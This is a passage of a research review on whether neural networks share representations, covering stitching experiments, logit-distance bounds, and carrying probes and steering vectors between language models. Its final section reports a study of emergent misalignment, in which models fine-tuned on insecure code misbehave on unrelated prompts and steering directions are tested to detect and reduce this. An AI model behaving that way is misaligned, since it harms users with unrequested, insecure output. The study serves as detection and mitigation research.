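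Nielsen and colleagues also report on two trained image classifiers with the same architecture. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is good evidence that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, more than in any of the simulated pairs. The last hidden layer also had only two units, so each classifier had to arrange ten classes in a plane.

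Closeness between two models' outputs does limit how much their representations can differ if the distance used is sensitive to small probabilities. The 2025 paper defines such a distance from the variation in differences of log-probabilities. It proves that if two models are within ε of each other, and certain matrices built from their representations are invertible, then a measure of the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 for a layer of 4,000 units. Even the two-unit image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

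A simpler condition comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let D be the average squared distance between the two models' logits, after centring them so that each input's logits sum to zero. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D/(mμ),

where m is the number of units and μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the m directions they occupy. Close logits therefore imply similar representations, but "close" means close relative to that weakest direction. The shared-colour pair fails for the same reason: its mismatch is tiny next to the total variance and as large as the label.

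A small KL divergence implies close logits only if neither model gives any output a probability below some threshold τ. The bound on D is then the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would therefore guarantee at best that D is below about 2,300.

The gap shows up in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In the 2026 experiments, students trained to match logits preserved more of the teacher's linearly readable concepts than students trained on KL divergence. Training on KL divergence can produce a student that matches the teacher's predictions but loses those concepts. Most transfer experiments report accuracy, which is cruder than either measure because it records only whether the top answer is right and discards the small probabilities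 that the positive results depend on.

### How much the map can do by itself

The guarantees above about stitching error and readouts all rely on a restricted map. Without a restriction, success is very little evidence of shared representations. Suppose the sender gives every input a different activation vector. An unrestricted map could recover the input from those activations, run the receiver's early layers on it, and output exactly the activations the receiver would have produced. Accuracy would equal the receiver's own, and the reconstruction error would be zero. Even a sender with random weights could meet this condition, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep their inputs distinct, ignoring rounding. Success would then be certain with or without shared representations, so its likelihood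 ratio would be 1.

Sutter and colleagues studied a related inference, that a network implements a particular algorithm. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, researchers look for an invertible map of the network's activations that isolates one variable of the algorithm. They then swap that variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm.

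The theorem is that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm matches any network in this sense, on five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

This is an existence proof, so the map it constructs may be impossible to learn from data or may fail on new inputs. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that such maps can often be learned. In one task, models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right one of two names. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect scores on held-out examples in randomly initialised Pythia language models, which cannot do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. But on a different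 task, with a small network, the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for one of the three candidate algorithms.

That favours linear maps for ruling out random networks, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce spurious successes. For example, a language model might have an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can define a new coordinate halfway between the gender unit and the verb direction. Swapping that coordinate's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman adds part of the gender difference along the verb direction, which changes "is" to "are". The experiment would wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose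 the number of the verb.

The theorem gives sufficient conditions for an invertible linear map to do this. One direction must separate the inputs into two clusters, and another, not parallel to the first, must steer the output. The clusters must also be tight enough relative to the margin around the steering threshold. The conditions don't require the model to connect the two directions. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

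They found such features in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the map made gender control verb number. Two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B was a more troubling case. Researchers had plausibly proposed that the model uses a "carry the one" variable, and they used the map to find a two-dimensional subspace that changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet removing that subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. They note that other parts of a model can compensate for a removed component, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need the subspace to add.

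A task-trained linear map between two models can connect a direction that happens to separate the sender's inputs to one that happens to steer the receiver. The combined system will then behave as though the models shared a feature. Fitting a map without labels doesn't reward this, but the map can still connect two unrelated directions if the features behind them occur together in the fitting data.

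## Stitching experiments on networks known to differ

Researchers can test whether a stitch can connect unrelated features in practice by training two networks to use different information and then stitching them together. If the combined network works, its success can't have depended on the networks using the same information.

### How a stitching experiment works

Researchers freeze the two half-networks and train only the map between them, called the stitch, usually on labelled examples. They then test the combined network on new examples.

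Most of these experiments use convolutional image networks, in which a layer holds a grid of positions with the same number of channels (units) at each. The stitch is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position. In a transformer, the stitch applies the same affine map to every token. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiver's error.

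### Why success looked like evidence

Lenc and Vedaldi built the first stitched networks, which they called "Franken-CNNs", in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. A network trained twice on the same data ends up with different weights each time, and they wanted to know whether the difference was real or only apparent. They counted two representations as equivalent if the stitched network performed as well as the originals. They saw that some map always exists if the sender's representation is invertible, so they required the map to be simple.

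Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether every training run produces its own incompatible internals, which they call the "snowflakes" scenario, or whether all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones, the "Anna Karenina" scenario. Their results favoured the second. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most 3 percentage points. The penalty was at most 5 points when the sender had learned its features without labels and the receiver with them. A sender trained on 25,000 images even improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

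Bansal and colleagues also argued that stitching measures similarity better than CKA does. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard them. In one comparison between a self-supervised and a supervised network, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. They considered the low penalty more accurate, reasoning that networks with "very different internal representations, would fail to be stitching connected". This is the "unless" premise again, and their main check on it was to use an untrained network as the sender, which gave a high penalty, especially at late layers.

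Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, connected networks without a trained stitch. They chose a few hundred inputs as anchors and replaced each activation vector with its cosine similarities to the anchors' activations. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave these cosines unchanged. If two networks differ only in those ways, a late half trained on one network's cosines can also work on the other's.

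Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 anchor words. After the conversion, a word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the word itself. Its ten nearest neighbours in the two sets overlapped much less, scoring 0.34 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applied the method to autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and then rebuild the image from it. When one autoencoder's encoder was joined to another's decoder, the error was up to a hundred times lower with relative representations than with ordinary ones.

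These successes are better evidence of similarity than a low stitching penalty because there is no map to fit, so the angles have to match. However, the autoencoders used relative representations throughout training, so we can't infer from their similarity how closely ordinary autoencoders would match.

### Distant layers that stitch

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) raised the first doubt in *Model Stitching* by stitching layers that should not match. They trained sixteen small ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections around their layers) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks at every combination of blocks. Each sender layer worked with nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, often with an accuracy near 90%, although they had expected it to work with only one or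 two receiver layers at a similar depth. Stitching mostly failed with untrained networks.

A layer near the output could thus replace one near the input, although researchers usually assume that such layers hold different information. Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The late layer might still contain everything the receiver needs, which could be as little as the class. Or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver by giving it unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answer. They looked for hacking by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's normal ones. Task-trained stitches usually produced activations further from normal than label-free stitches did, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to show which explanation was right.

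### Coloured digits

Hernandez and colleagues still considered stitching a promising way to compare what networks do. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether it could detect a difference that they had built in. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained ResNet-18 networks on several versions:

- For the digit network, the background colour was random and the label was the digit.
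- For the colour network, the digit was random and the label was the colour.
- For the colour-only network, the images were plain coloured squares and the label was the colour.

They then trained and tested stitches on images in which every digit had its own colour, so that all 0s were on red and all 1s on green. The digit network alone scored 97.8% on these images. The score rose to 99.9% with the colour-only network as sender and the cut before the first residual block. Every sender they tried beat the digit network's own score at all five cuts.

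The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, since the test images contained digits. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a receiver trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the stitched network scored 100% on the squares at every cut. The stitched network had learned to output "0" for red and "1" for green, although its late layers had been trained only on handwritten digits.

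They also stitched a network to itself after shifting the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well at later layers, with some loss at early ones for greyscale digits. A network that can tell 7s from 8s must represent them differently, so the stitch succeeded by matching two different representations.

Finally, they replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, and added a little noise to produce thousands of examples of each. The stitch connected these to the digit network with no loss of accuracy.

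### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. Linear algebra explains why such clusters can be enough.

Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters. Let the columns of M be the ten cluster means, and let the columns of T be any ten points that the receiver classifies as 0 to 9. If the means are linearly independent, the matrix

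W = T(M′M)⁻¹M′

satisfies WM = T, so it sends each mean exactly to its target. An activation at distance r from its cluster mean lands at most r‖W‖ from the target, where ‖W‖ here is the most that W can stretch any vector. If the clusters are tight enough, the receiver classifies every input correctly.

For example, suppose red squares cluster at (1, 0) and green squares at (0, 1), and the receiver classifies (5, 2) as "0" and (−1, 3) as "1". The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (−1, 3) sends red to "0" and green to "1". Swapping the columns sends red to "1" and green to "0" with equal accuracy. Ten clusters and ten targets have 10! (3,628,800) possible pairings, and a linear map exists for each. The training labels determine which pairing the stitch learns, so high accuracy can't be evidence that the pairing was already present in the two networks.

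The proof covers an unrestricted linear map. A 1×1 convolution is more restricted because it applies the same small map at every position in the grid, so it can't match every set of targets. Stitching can still succeed, because many different activations will make the receiver give the right answer. The restriction may help explain why some stitches fail at early layers, where networks often have fewer channels and larger grids.

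Smith and colleagues tested the cluster explanation by spreading out the random clusters. Accuracy with a digit receiver fell, as predicted, but only from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1. The fall may be small because random clusters in thousands of dimensions hardly overlap even at the larger radius.

How much these results count against shared representations depends partly on how "shared" is defined. When every digit has its own colour, a colour network and a digit network sort the images into the same ten groups. If their late layers keep little except the class, those layers may be similar on these images, and CKA could score them as similar too. The networks would differ on a 1 with a red background, which the colour network would classify as 0. Smith and colleagues require similar representations to capture the same patterns in the input, which is stricter than requiring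 two activation matrices to agree on one set of images.

That defence doesn't apply to the experiments with coloured squares or shifted labels. There, the stitched activations don't need to resemble the receiver's own activations for the same input, because the labels differ from the answers the receiver would normally give.

### Larger networks

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared most results with the receiver's accuracy on its own task, a demanding baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent for each place where they cut the networks.

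| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

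In the birdsong case, the receiver identified ten bird species from pictures of sound recordings. The sender was an ImageNet network that processed photographs from ten classes, and the stitch had to assign each class to a bird. The 88.4% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the receiver's linear readout follows a cut before the final layer. A stitch there is equivalent to a probe on the sender, as Insulla and colleagues' lemma implies, so the score shows only what was already known, that an ImageNet network separates ten ImageNet classes. At every earlier cut, where the stitched network also used other layers of the birdsong network, it did not reach the baseline.

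The experiment with random clusters undermines the inference from stitching more seriously. The stitch connected 1,000 clusters of noise to an ImageNet network at block 3, with several nonlinear layers still to follow, and reached 96.59%. There was no sender network, so there were no learned features for the receiver to share. But noise clusters are easier to separate than photographs, so this result doesn't show how often two real but dissimilar networks would stitch at that depth.

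Stylized ImageNet alters the ImageNet photographs so that local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape. An ordinary ImageNet network relies heavily on texture, but it could be stitched into the shape-trained network from block 3 onwards. Stitching in the opposite direction failed at every stitching point. Smith and colleagues think this is probably because the shape-trained network was less accurate to begin with, so its clusters were less distinct.

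Smith and colleagues also stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, which turned clothes into recognisable digits. One version paired classes across the two datasets, for example bags with 0s. Another used no class labels and paired clothing codes with digit codes to minimise the total distance between them, which gave clearer digits. They judged the images only by eye, but the result shows that removing labels doesn't prevent such a stitch from working if the fitting procedure can still choose which inputs to pair.

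### What failure means

Smith and colleagues concede that some stitches fail. On ImageNet, they trained each stitch for only 20 epochs (passes through the data), without tuning, and ran most experiments once. Longer training might have made stitching work at some early layers. A stitch may fail because no good linear map exists or because training didn't find one. With VGG19, an older type of convolutional network, repeated attempts to connect random clusters to one receiver gave results from 40% to 80%.

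Another reason an untrained sender's failure is ambiguous is that untrained layers can preserve clusters that are obvious in the input but blur others. When Smith and colleagues passed plain coloured squares through an untrained ResNet-18 and stitched it into a greyscale-digit network, accuracy was 100% at every cut. A linear probe on untrained networks also identified the colours perfectly at every depth. For handwritten digits, the probe's accuracy fell from about 98% at the first cut to 83% at the last. The untrained sender in Bansal and colleagues' control may therefore fail because it blurs the classes, so its failure doesn't show whether a trained sender with different features would fail too.

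A rise in accuracy also does not show that the sender has the better representation. The colour-only sender raised the digit network from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit sender raised the colour-only network from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that criterion, each representation is better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitch was doing part of the task. Bansal and colleagues' comparison of wide and narrow networks avoids this contradiction because accuracy improved only when the wider network was the sender.

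These experiments show that the probability of stitching succeeding without shared features, one term in the likelihood ratio, can be close to 1 when the classes are well separated at the cut. They don't give a general success rate for dissimilar networks. Bansal and colleagues' successes at middle layers are probably their most informative, because late layers have clear clusters and early layers are so close to the input that even an untrained sender may do fairly well.

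### Stitches that prefer the wrong layer

Balogh and Jelasity found evidence for the hacking explanation by testing whether similarity measures rate a layer as most similar to itself. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten ViT-Ti networks (small vision transformers) on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they recorded which layer of the same network scored as most similar. They then tested whether the corresponding layer scored highest in a network with the same architecture but different starting weights. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications for each measure.

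| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained map, by accuracy | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Label-free map, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Label-free map, by reconstruction error | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Distance after the best rotation | 100 | 100 | 19.17 | 18.33 |
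| Weighted CCA | 100 | 100 | 12.50 | 8.33 |
| Guessing | 12.50 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 8.33 |

The same-network test is very easy. A layer can reproduce itself with zero error, so a label-free map is almost guaranteed to score 100%. This makes the failure of task-trained maps more serious. They may fail partly because many stitches reach nearly the same high accuracy, so small differences decide which one scores best. Even so, a measure that scores distant layers as highly as identical ones is not much use for judging similarity.

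Balogh and Jelasity started every task-trained stitch from the label-free solution. When they stitched a layer to itself, this starting map left the activations unchanged, yet training sometimes moved away from it. They also trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could often separate the task-trained stitch's output from normal activations almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. When a label-free stitch was accurate, its output usually looked normal. Task training thus gained accuracy by giving the receiving network activations outside its normal range.

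CKA and the label-free map's reconstruction error were both good at finding corresponding layers between ResNet-18 networks. On ViT-Ti, every measure did badly, and even the best, CKA, found the corresponding layer only about a third of the time. The measures may be poor on transformers, or different ViT-Ti networks may divide the computation differently between their layers, in which case the test is wrong about which layers correspond.

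### Repairs to stitching

Label-free fitting removes the reward for hacking. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) accepts that matching features is often more reliable than task training for analysing representations. It also uses stitching to combine models with complementary strengths, which needs good performance but no claim of similarity.

A label-free map fitted on the same inputs also avoids the shifted-label problem, because its target for a 7 is the receiver's own activation for that 7. But it doesn't reliably detect when two networks use different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues added a coloured pixel to each CIFAR-10 image to give away its class. They trained a sender on these images and stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary ones. The sender performed only slightly above chance without the pixels, so it had learned little else. Yet every standard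 stitching method, including direct matching, gave high similarity at deep layers.

The cluster argument suggests why. Both networks group the images by class, one using the pixel and the other using the object. A least-squares fit on those images will map each of the sender's clusters to the receiver's cluster for the same class. The fit doesn't need labels, because it pairs the two networks' representations of each image.

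Checks for abnormal activations, such as Balogh and Jelasity's detectors, can detect a stitch that succeeds by hacking, but not one that produces a normal activation for the wrong input. For example, a map that sends 7s into the middle of the receiver's normal cluster of 8s could pass. The checks also take a lot of compute. Balogh and Jelasity trained 130 detectors, and their whole study took more than one and a half years of GPU time.

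Stitching in both directions rules out cases where the sender contains more information than the receiver. It does little to rule out cases where the stitch only matches clusters, because a map from ten means to ten targets usually has a counterpart in the other direction. Almudévar and Ortega, who recommend the two-way test, show that training a stitch on labels estimates how much usable information about the task the sender lacks. When every digit has its own colour, colour and shape each determine the label, so neither network lacks any of that information.

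Athanasiadis and colleagues propose **invariance-aware stitching**, which tests more directly whether the two networks rely on the same cues. For each training image, they adjust random noise until it produces nearly the same sender activations at the cut as the real image. They train the stitch on these synthetic images, using the receiver's response to each one as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on the same cues as the sender, it should respond to a synthetic image much as it does to the original. If it relies on other cues, its two responses will be unrelated, and the stitch will learn a map that fails on real images.

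With this method, agreement between the pixel-trained sender and the ordinary receiver quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Agreement fell more gradually for senders trained on ordinary images, including one that had learned its features without labels. The method also greatly reduced a related problem, in which a stitch picks up coloured pixels that neither network saw during training. The method doesn't work when training uses only true labels, because the target then doesn't depend on the receiver's responses.

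This repair comes closest to answering Smith and colleagues, but a low score needs careful interpretation. The synthetic images can look nothing like photographs, and separately trained networks often ignore different features of the input. Two networks could therefore agree on every natural image and still score low on the synthetic ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues found greater agreement between networks trained to resist adversarial changes to images than in any other pairing they tried, which fits earlier findings that such training makes networks less idiosyncratic in what they ignore. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their method against, and they tested only image classifiers.

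An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation vector. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) points out that such a stitch can draw on activity that has no effect in the sender, and that it needs to find only one vector that produces each required behaviour. Grant's method instead learns a rotation and a scale for each model, which divide its activations into a part that controls behaviour and a remainder. It transfers only the first part and leaves the receiver's remainder in place. The method trains on swaps between the models in both directions and on swaps between inputs within each model, and reports the result for the worse direction.

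Grant compared the methods on small recurrent networks that count the items in a sequence and then produce the same number of responses. A stitch restricted to two dimensions worked almost perfectly, while the new method needed about four. The new method also distinguished recurrent networks from transformers that recompute the count at each step instead of storing it. Transferring the transformers' hidden state therefore didn't transfer the count, although the CKA score between the recurrent networks and the transformers was fairly high.

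The general cluster argument doesn't apply if the maps are restricted to rotations and uniform scaling, because such maps can't send ten means to ten arbitrary targets. They can still pair the means in any order if all ten are equally far apart in both models. Grant also concedes that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity, and Sutter and colleagues' result on spurious features applies to some rotations too. The coloured-digit networks would be a useful test, since a method for detecting shared cues should find no match between a colour sender and a digit receiver.

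## Probes and steering vectors carried between language models

A stitch trained on a task can score well by learning the task itself. Experiments that transfer a single direction from one language model to another mostly avoid this problem, because researchers first fit a linear map between the models without using task labels, usually by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). They then apply the map to the source model's direction and compare the resulting direction's effect in the target model with the effects of the target's own direction and of meaningless directions of the same length.

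Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Atlas-Alignment* to look up concepts in unfamiliar models. They started with a feature in Google's Gemma model that responds to chess terms. Using a rotation fitted on ordinary text, they found units in Meta's Llama models that respond most strongly to passages about chess games.

### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Carrying a steering vector from a source model to a target model uses the forward map, while carrying a probe needs the reverse map. Suppose the forward map turns source activations h into target activations Mh + b. Adding a steering vector δ to h changes the mapped activations to M(h + δ) + b = (Mh + b) + Mδ, so the carried steering vector is Mδ.

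A probe w gives an activation vector h the score w·h. If N is the reverse map, which takes the target model's activations to the source model's, then a target activation h gets the score w·(Nh) = (N′w)·h, where N′ is the transpose of N, plus a constant that shifts every score equally. The carried probe is therefore N′w.

For example, suppose the target is a copy of the source, except that its first unit's activations are ten times larger. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because the same change in the first unit is now ten times larger. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because the smaller weight offsets the larger activations. Applying the steering rule to the probe would give the first unit a hundred times too much weight relative to the second. If the map between the models is a rotation, the two rules agree.

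The best probe and the best steering vector can also differ within one model. Sadeghi and Becker compared them for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The usual steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A probe can separate the two groups better by giving less weight to directions in which texts vary for other reasons. The best probes ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

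### How much of a tool's effect survives

The usual score for a carried tool is its recovery:

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (native − baseline)

"Native" is the result with the target's own tool, and "baseline" is the result with no tool. For example, Gemma-2-9B correctly answers 64% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, without help. Using its own correctness direction to choose the answers raises this to 85%, a gain of 21 points. A carried direction that reached 80% would recover 16 of those points, or 76% of the gain. Recovery can exceed 100%, and it is negative if the carried tool does worse than no tool.

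Armstrong and colleagues measured recovery over 110 ordered pairs of models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. To find their correctness direction, they took 50 labelled questions, subtracted the average activation for each question's wrong answers from the activation for its right answer, and averaged the differences. They then used the direction to score new candidate answers. Their sentiment probe was the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative film reviews. Since both tools are differences of averages, the researchers could map the source model's activations for the example texts and rebuild the tool in the target model, which amounts to sending the tool itself forward through the map.

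The experiments varied the texts used to fit the map. The "ordinary questions" covered nine subjects. The added texts were unlabeled and of the kind each tool is applied to, with candidate answers for the correctness direction and reviews for the sentiment probe. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Direction and fitting data | ARC recovery (%) | TruthfulQA recovery (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
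|---|---|---|---|
| Carried, ordinary questions | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Carried, ordinary questions plus texts of the relevant kind | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Carried, ordinary questions plus similar texts from other datasets | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Carried, GSM8K only | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Random source direction, ordinary questions | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
| Random target direction, no map | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |
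| Target's own tool | 100 | 100 | 89.5 |

The refusal direction followed the same pattern, with recovery rising from 54% to 102%.

The random directions' ARC figures are close to what guessing would produce. The target models averaged about 57% correct on ARC without a direction and about 79% with their own directions. Guessing among four options gives 25%, which works out to (25 − 57)/(79 − 57), or about −145%. An arbitrary direction therefore can't replace a carried one. However, the 16% for ARC is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −23% to 46%.

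A target model might also yield the same tool without the source. To check this, Armstrong and colleagues took the direction along which the target's activations for unlabelled candidate answers varied most. On TruthfulQA, this direction recovered 86% of the gain, more than the one carried through the ordinary-question map. On ARC, it recovered −14%, compared with 88% for the direction carried through the better map, so ARC is the better test of whether the source contributes anything.

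### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of the fitting data with a short proof. Let δ be a tool in the source, and suppose the target's activations y really are a linear function of the source's activations x, plus noise:

y = xA + b + noise.

The target's own tool is then δA on average. Ridge regression doesn't recover A exactly, so along each principal direction of the fitting data it transmits only a fraction s/(s + λ) of the tool, where s is the sum of squared deviations in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. This fraction is close to 1 where the data vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all.

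The coverage score c is the length of what remains of δ after this shrinkage, divided by its original length. If θ is the angle between the average carried tool and the average native tool, then

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²).

The factor κ is at least 1, and is larger when A shrinks the tool relative to the direction that A stretches most. For example, suppose the tool is (0.8, 0.6), A changes nothing, and the fitting data vary greatly along the first axis and not at all along the second. The map carries the tool to (0.8, 0). Coverage is 0.8, κ is 1, and the carried tool is about 37 degrees from the native one, which is the maximum the bound allows.

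For the ARC direction, average coverage was 0.31 with GSM8K, 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with relevant texts added. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction is applied to a question together with a candidate answer. The bound is loose at these values, and at a coverage of 0.58 it rules nothing out unless κ is below about 1.2. The observed relationship between coverage and recovery is stronger evidence. Across thousands of runs, their rank correlation was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment.

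Coverage depends almost entirely on the source model and the fitting texts. The target affects it only through the choice of λ. When coverage is low, we should expect transfer to fail even between models that correspond perfectly, so the failure is only weak evidence that they don't share representations.

### What "shared" means when the result depends on the map's data

Two models can appear to share a correctness direction or not, depending on the texts used to fit the map between them. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as agreement within the regions covered by those texts. Maps fitted on one subject predicted the target's activations fairly well on new questions from that subject, with an average R² of 0.48 at mid-depth, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the subject's average. On the other eight subjects, R² fell to −1.94. One map fitted on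 all nine subjects reached 0.47, nearly matching the single-subject maps on their own subjects. A map fitted on eight subjects still failed on the ninth, with an R² of −0.62.

The success of the joint map suggests, but doesn't prove, that one linear relation holds across all nine subjects. Activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, and if different subjects occupy different directions, a single linear map can transform each subject differently. It could then fit all nine even if the relation between the models differed between subjects.

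Adding relevant texts also makes it easier for least squares to connect two different cues, as happened with the coloured pixels in the stitching experiments. One model might distinguish correct answers by their textbook style and another by stored facts. The carried direction will then work on new questions where the two cues still agree. Fitting on texts from other datasets reduces this risk, but only for cues specific to one dataset. A better test would use questions where the suspected cues disagree.

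For this reason I would put more weight on the map fitted on ordinary questions, despite its lower scores. Its fitting data included no film reviews, yet a sentiment probe transferred through it reached 81.7% accuracy, keeping about 80% of the native probe's advantage over chance (50%). That is hard to explain without some correspondence between the two models' sentiment directions.

Near-perfect recovery can occur even when the rest of the layer matches poorly. At the depth where the correctness and sentiment tools operate, the best linear map explained only about 38% of the variance in the target's activations for ordinary questions. In a slightly larger set of models, pairs shared 35% of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours at that depth. Their average linear CKA was 0.84, compared with 0.02 when Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the pairing of prompts. The tools transfer because a few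 directions match well, and the experiment tests those directions.

A high CKA between two models doesn't show that training made their representations similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports an average CKA of 0.86 between untrained language models and 0.61 between trained ones.

### Carried probes and carried steering vectors

Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read the target's activations, not to change them. Sadeghi and Becker tested both uses, with a different transfer rule for each kind of tool. Their twelve cases covered two concepts and all six ordered pairs of three models. They fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts that were not chosen for those concepts. To compare steering vectors fairly, they set each one's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the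 same amount.

Carried probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's performance above chance. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept less than the probe did. Before running the tests, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By those criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering result fell between the thresholds. One case showed strong sharing for the probe only, and two showed it for both.

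The gap between probes and steering vectors is suggestive but not conclusive. Probe scores were near their maximum, which compresses differences between good probes. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65–79% and still did better than steering in nine of the twelve cases. All twelve involve the same three models, so they are not independent.

The maps may cause part of the loss in steering. They explained 48–70% of the variance for neutral texts but only 13–47% for texts about the concepts. If the coverage account is right, we should expect neutral text to carry some tools badly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore say that no pair can be classed as sharing neither tool.

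A direction carried from one model to another can work only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions that the map between them connects. This is a much weaker condition than having identical representations. A probe is easier to transfer than a steering vector because it only has to detect something in the target model that correlates with the concept, while a steering vector has to change something that the target's later layers use.

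### When a random direction works as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found large steering effects, but they were weak evidence that the models share representations. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 prompts contained unrequested code. The steering direction was the fine-tuned model's average final-layer activation minus the original model's.

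Subtracting a model's own direction removed code from between 21 and 51 answers. Directions carried from other models worked in 6 of 12 cases, removing code from between 13 and 46 answers. Syed had required every control to have less than half the effect of the direction being tested, and none of the six passed. In all six, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect of the carried one, and in five, a direction perpendicular to it did too. Within a single model, three of the four directions passed, and the fourth passed or failed depending on which random direction served as the control.

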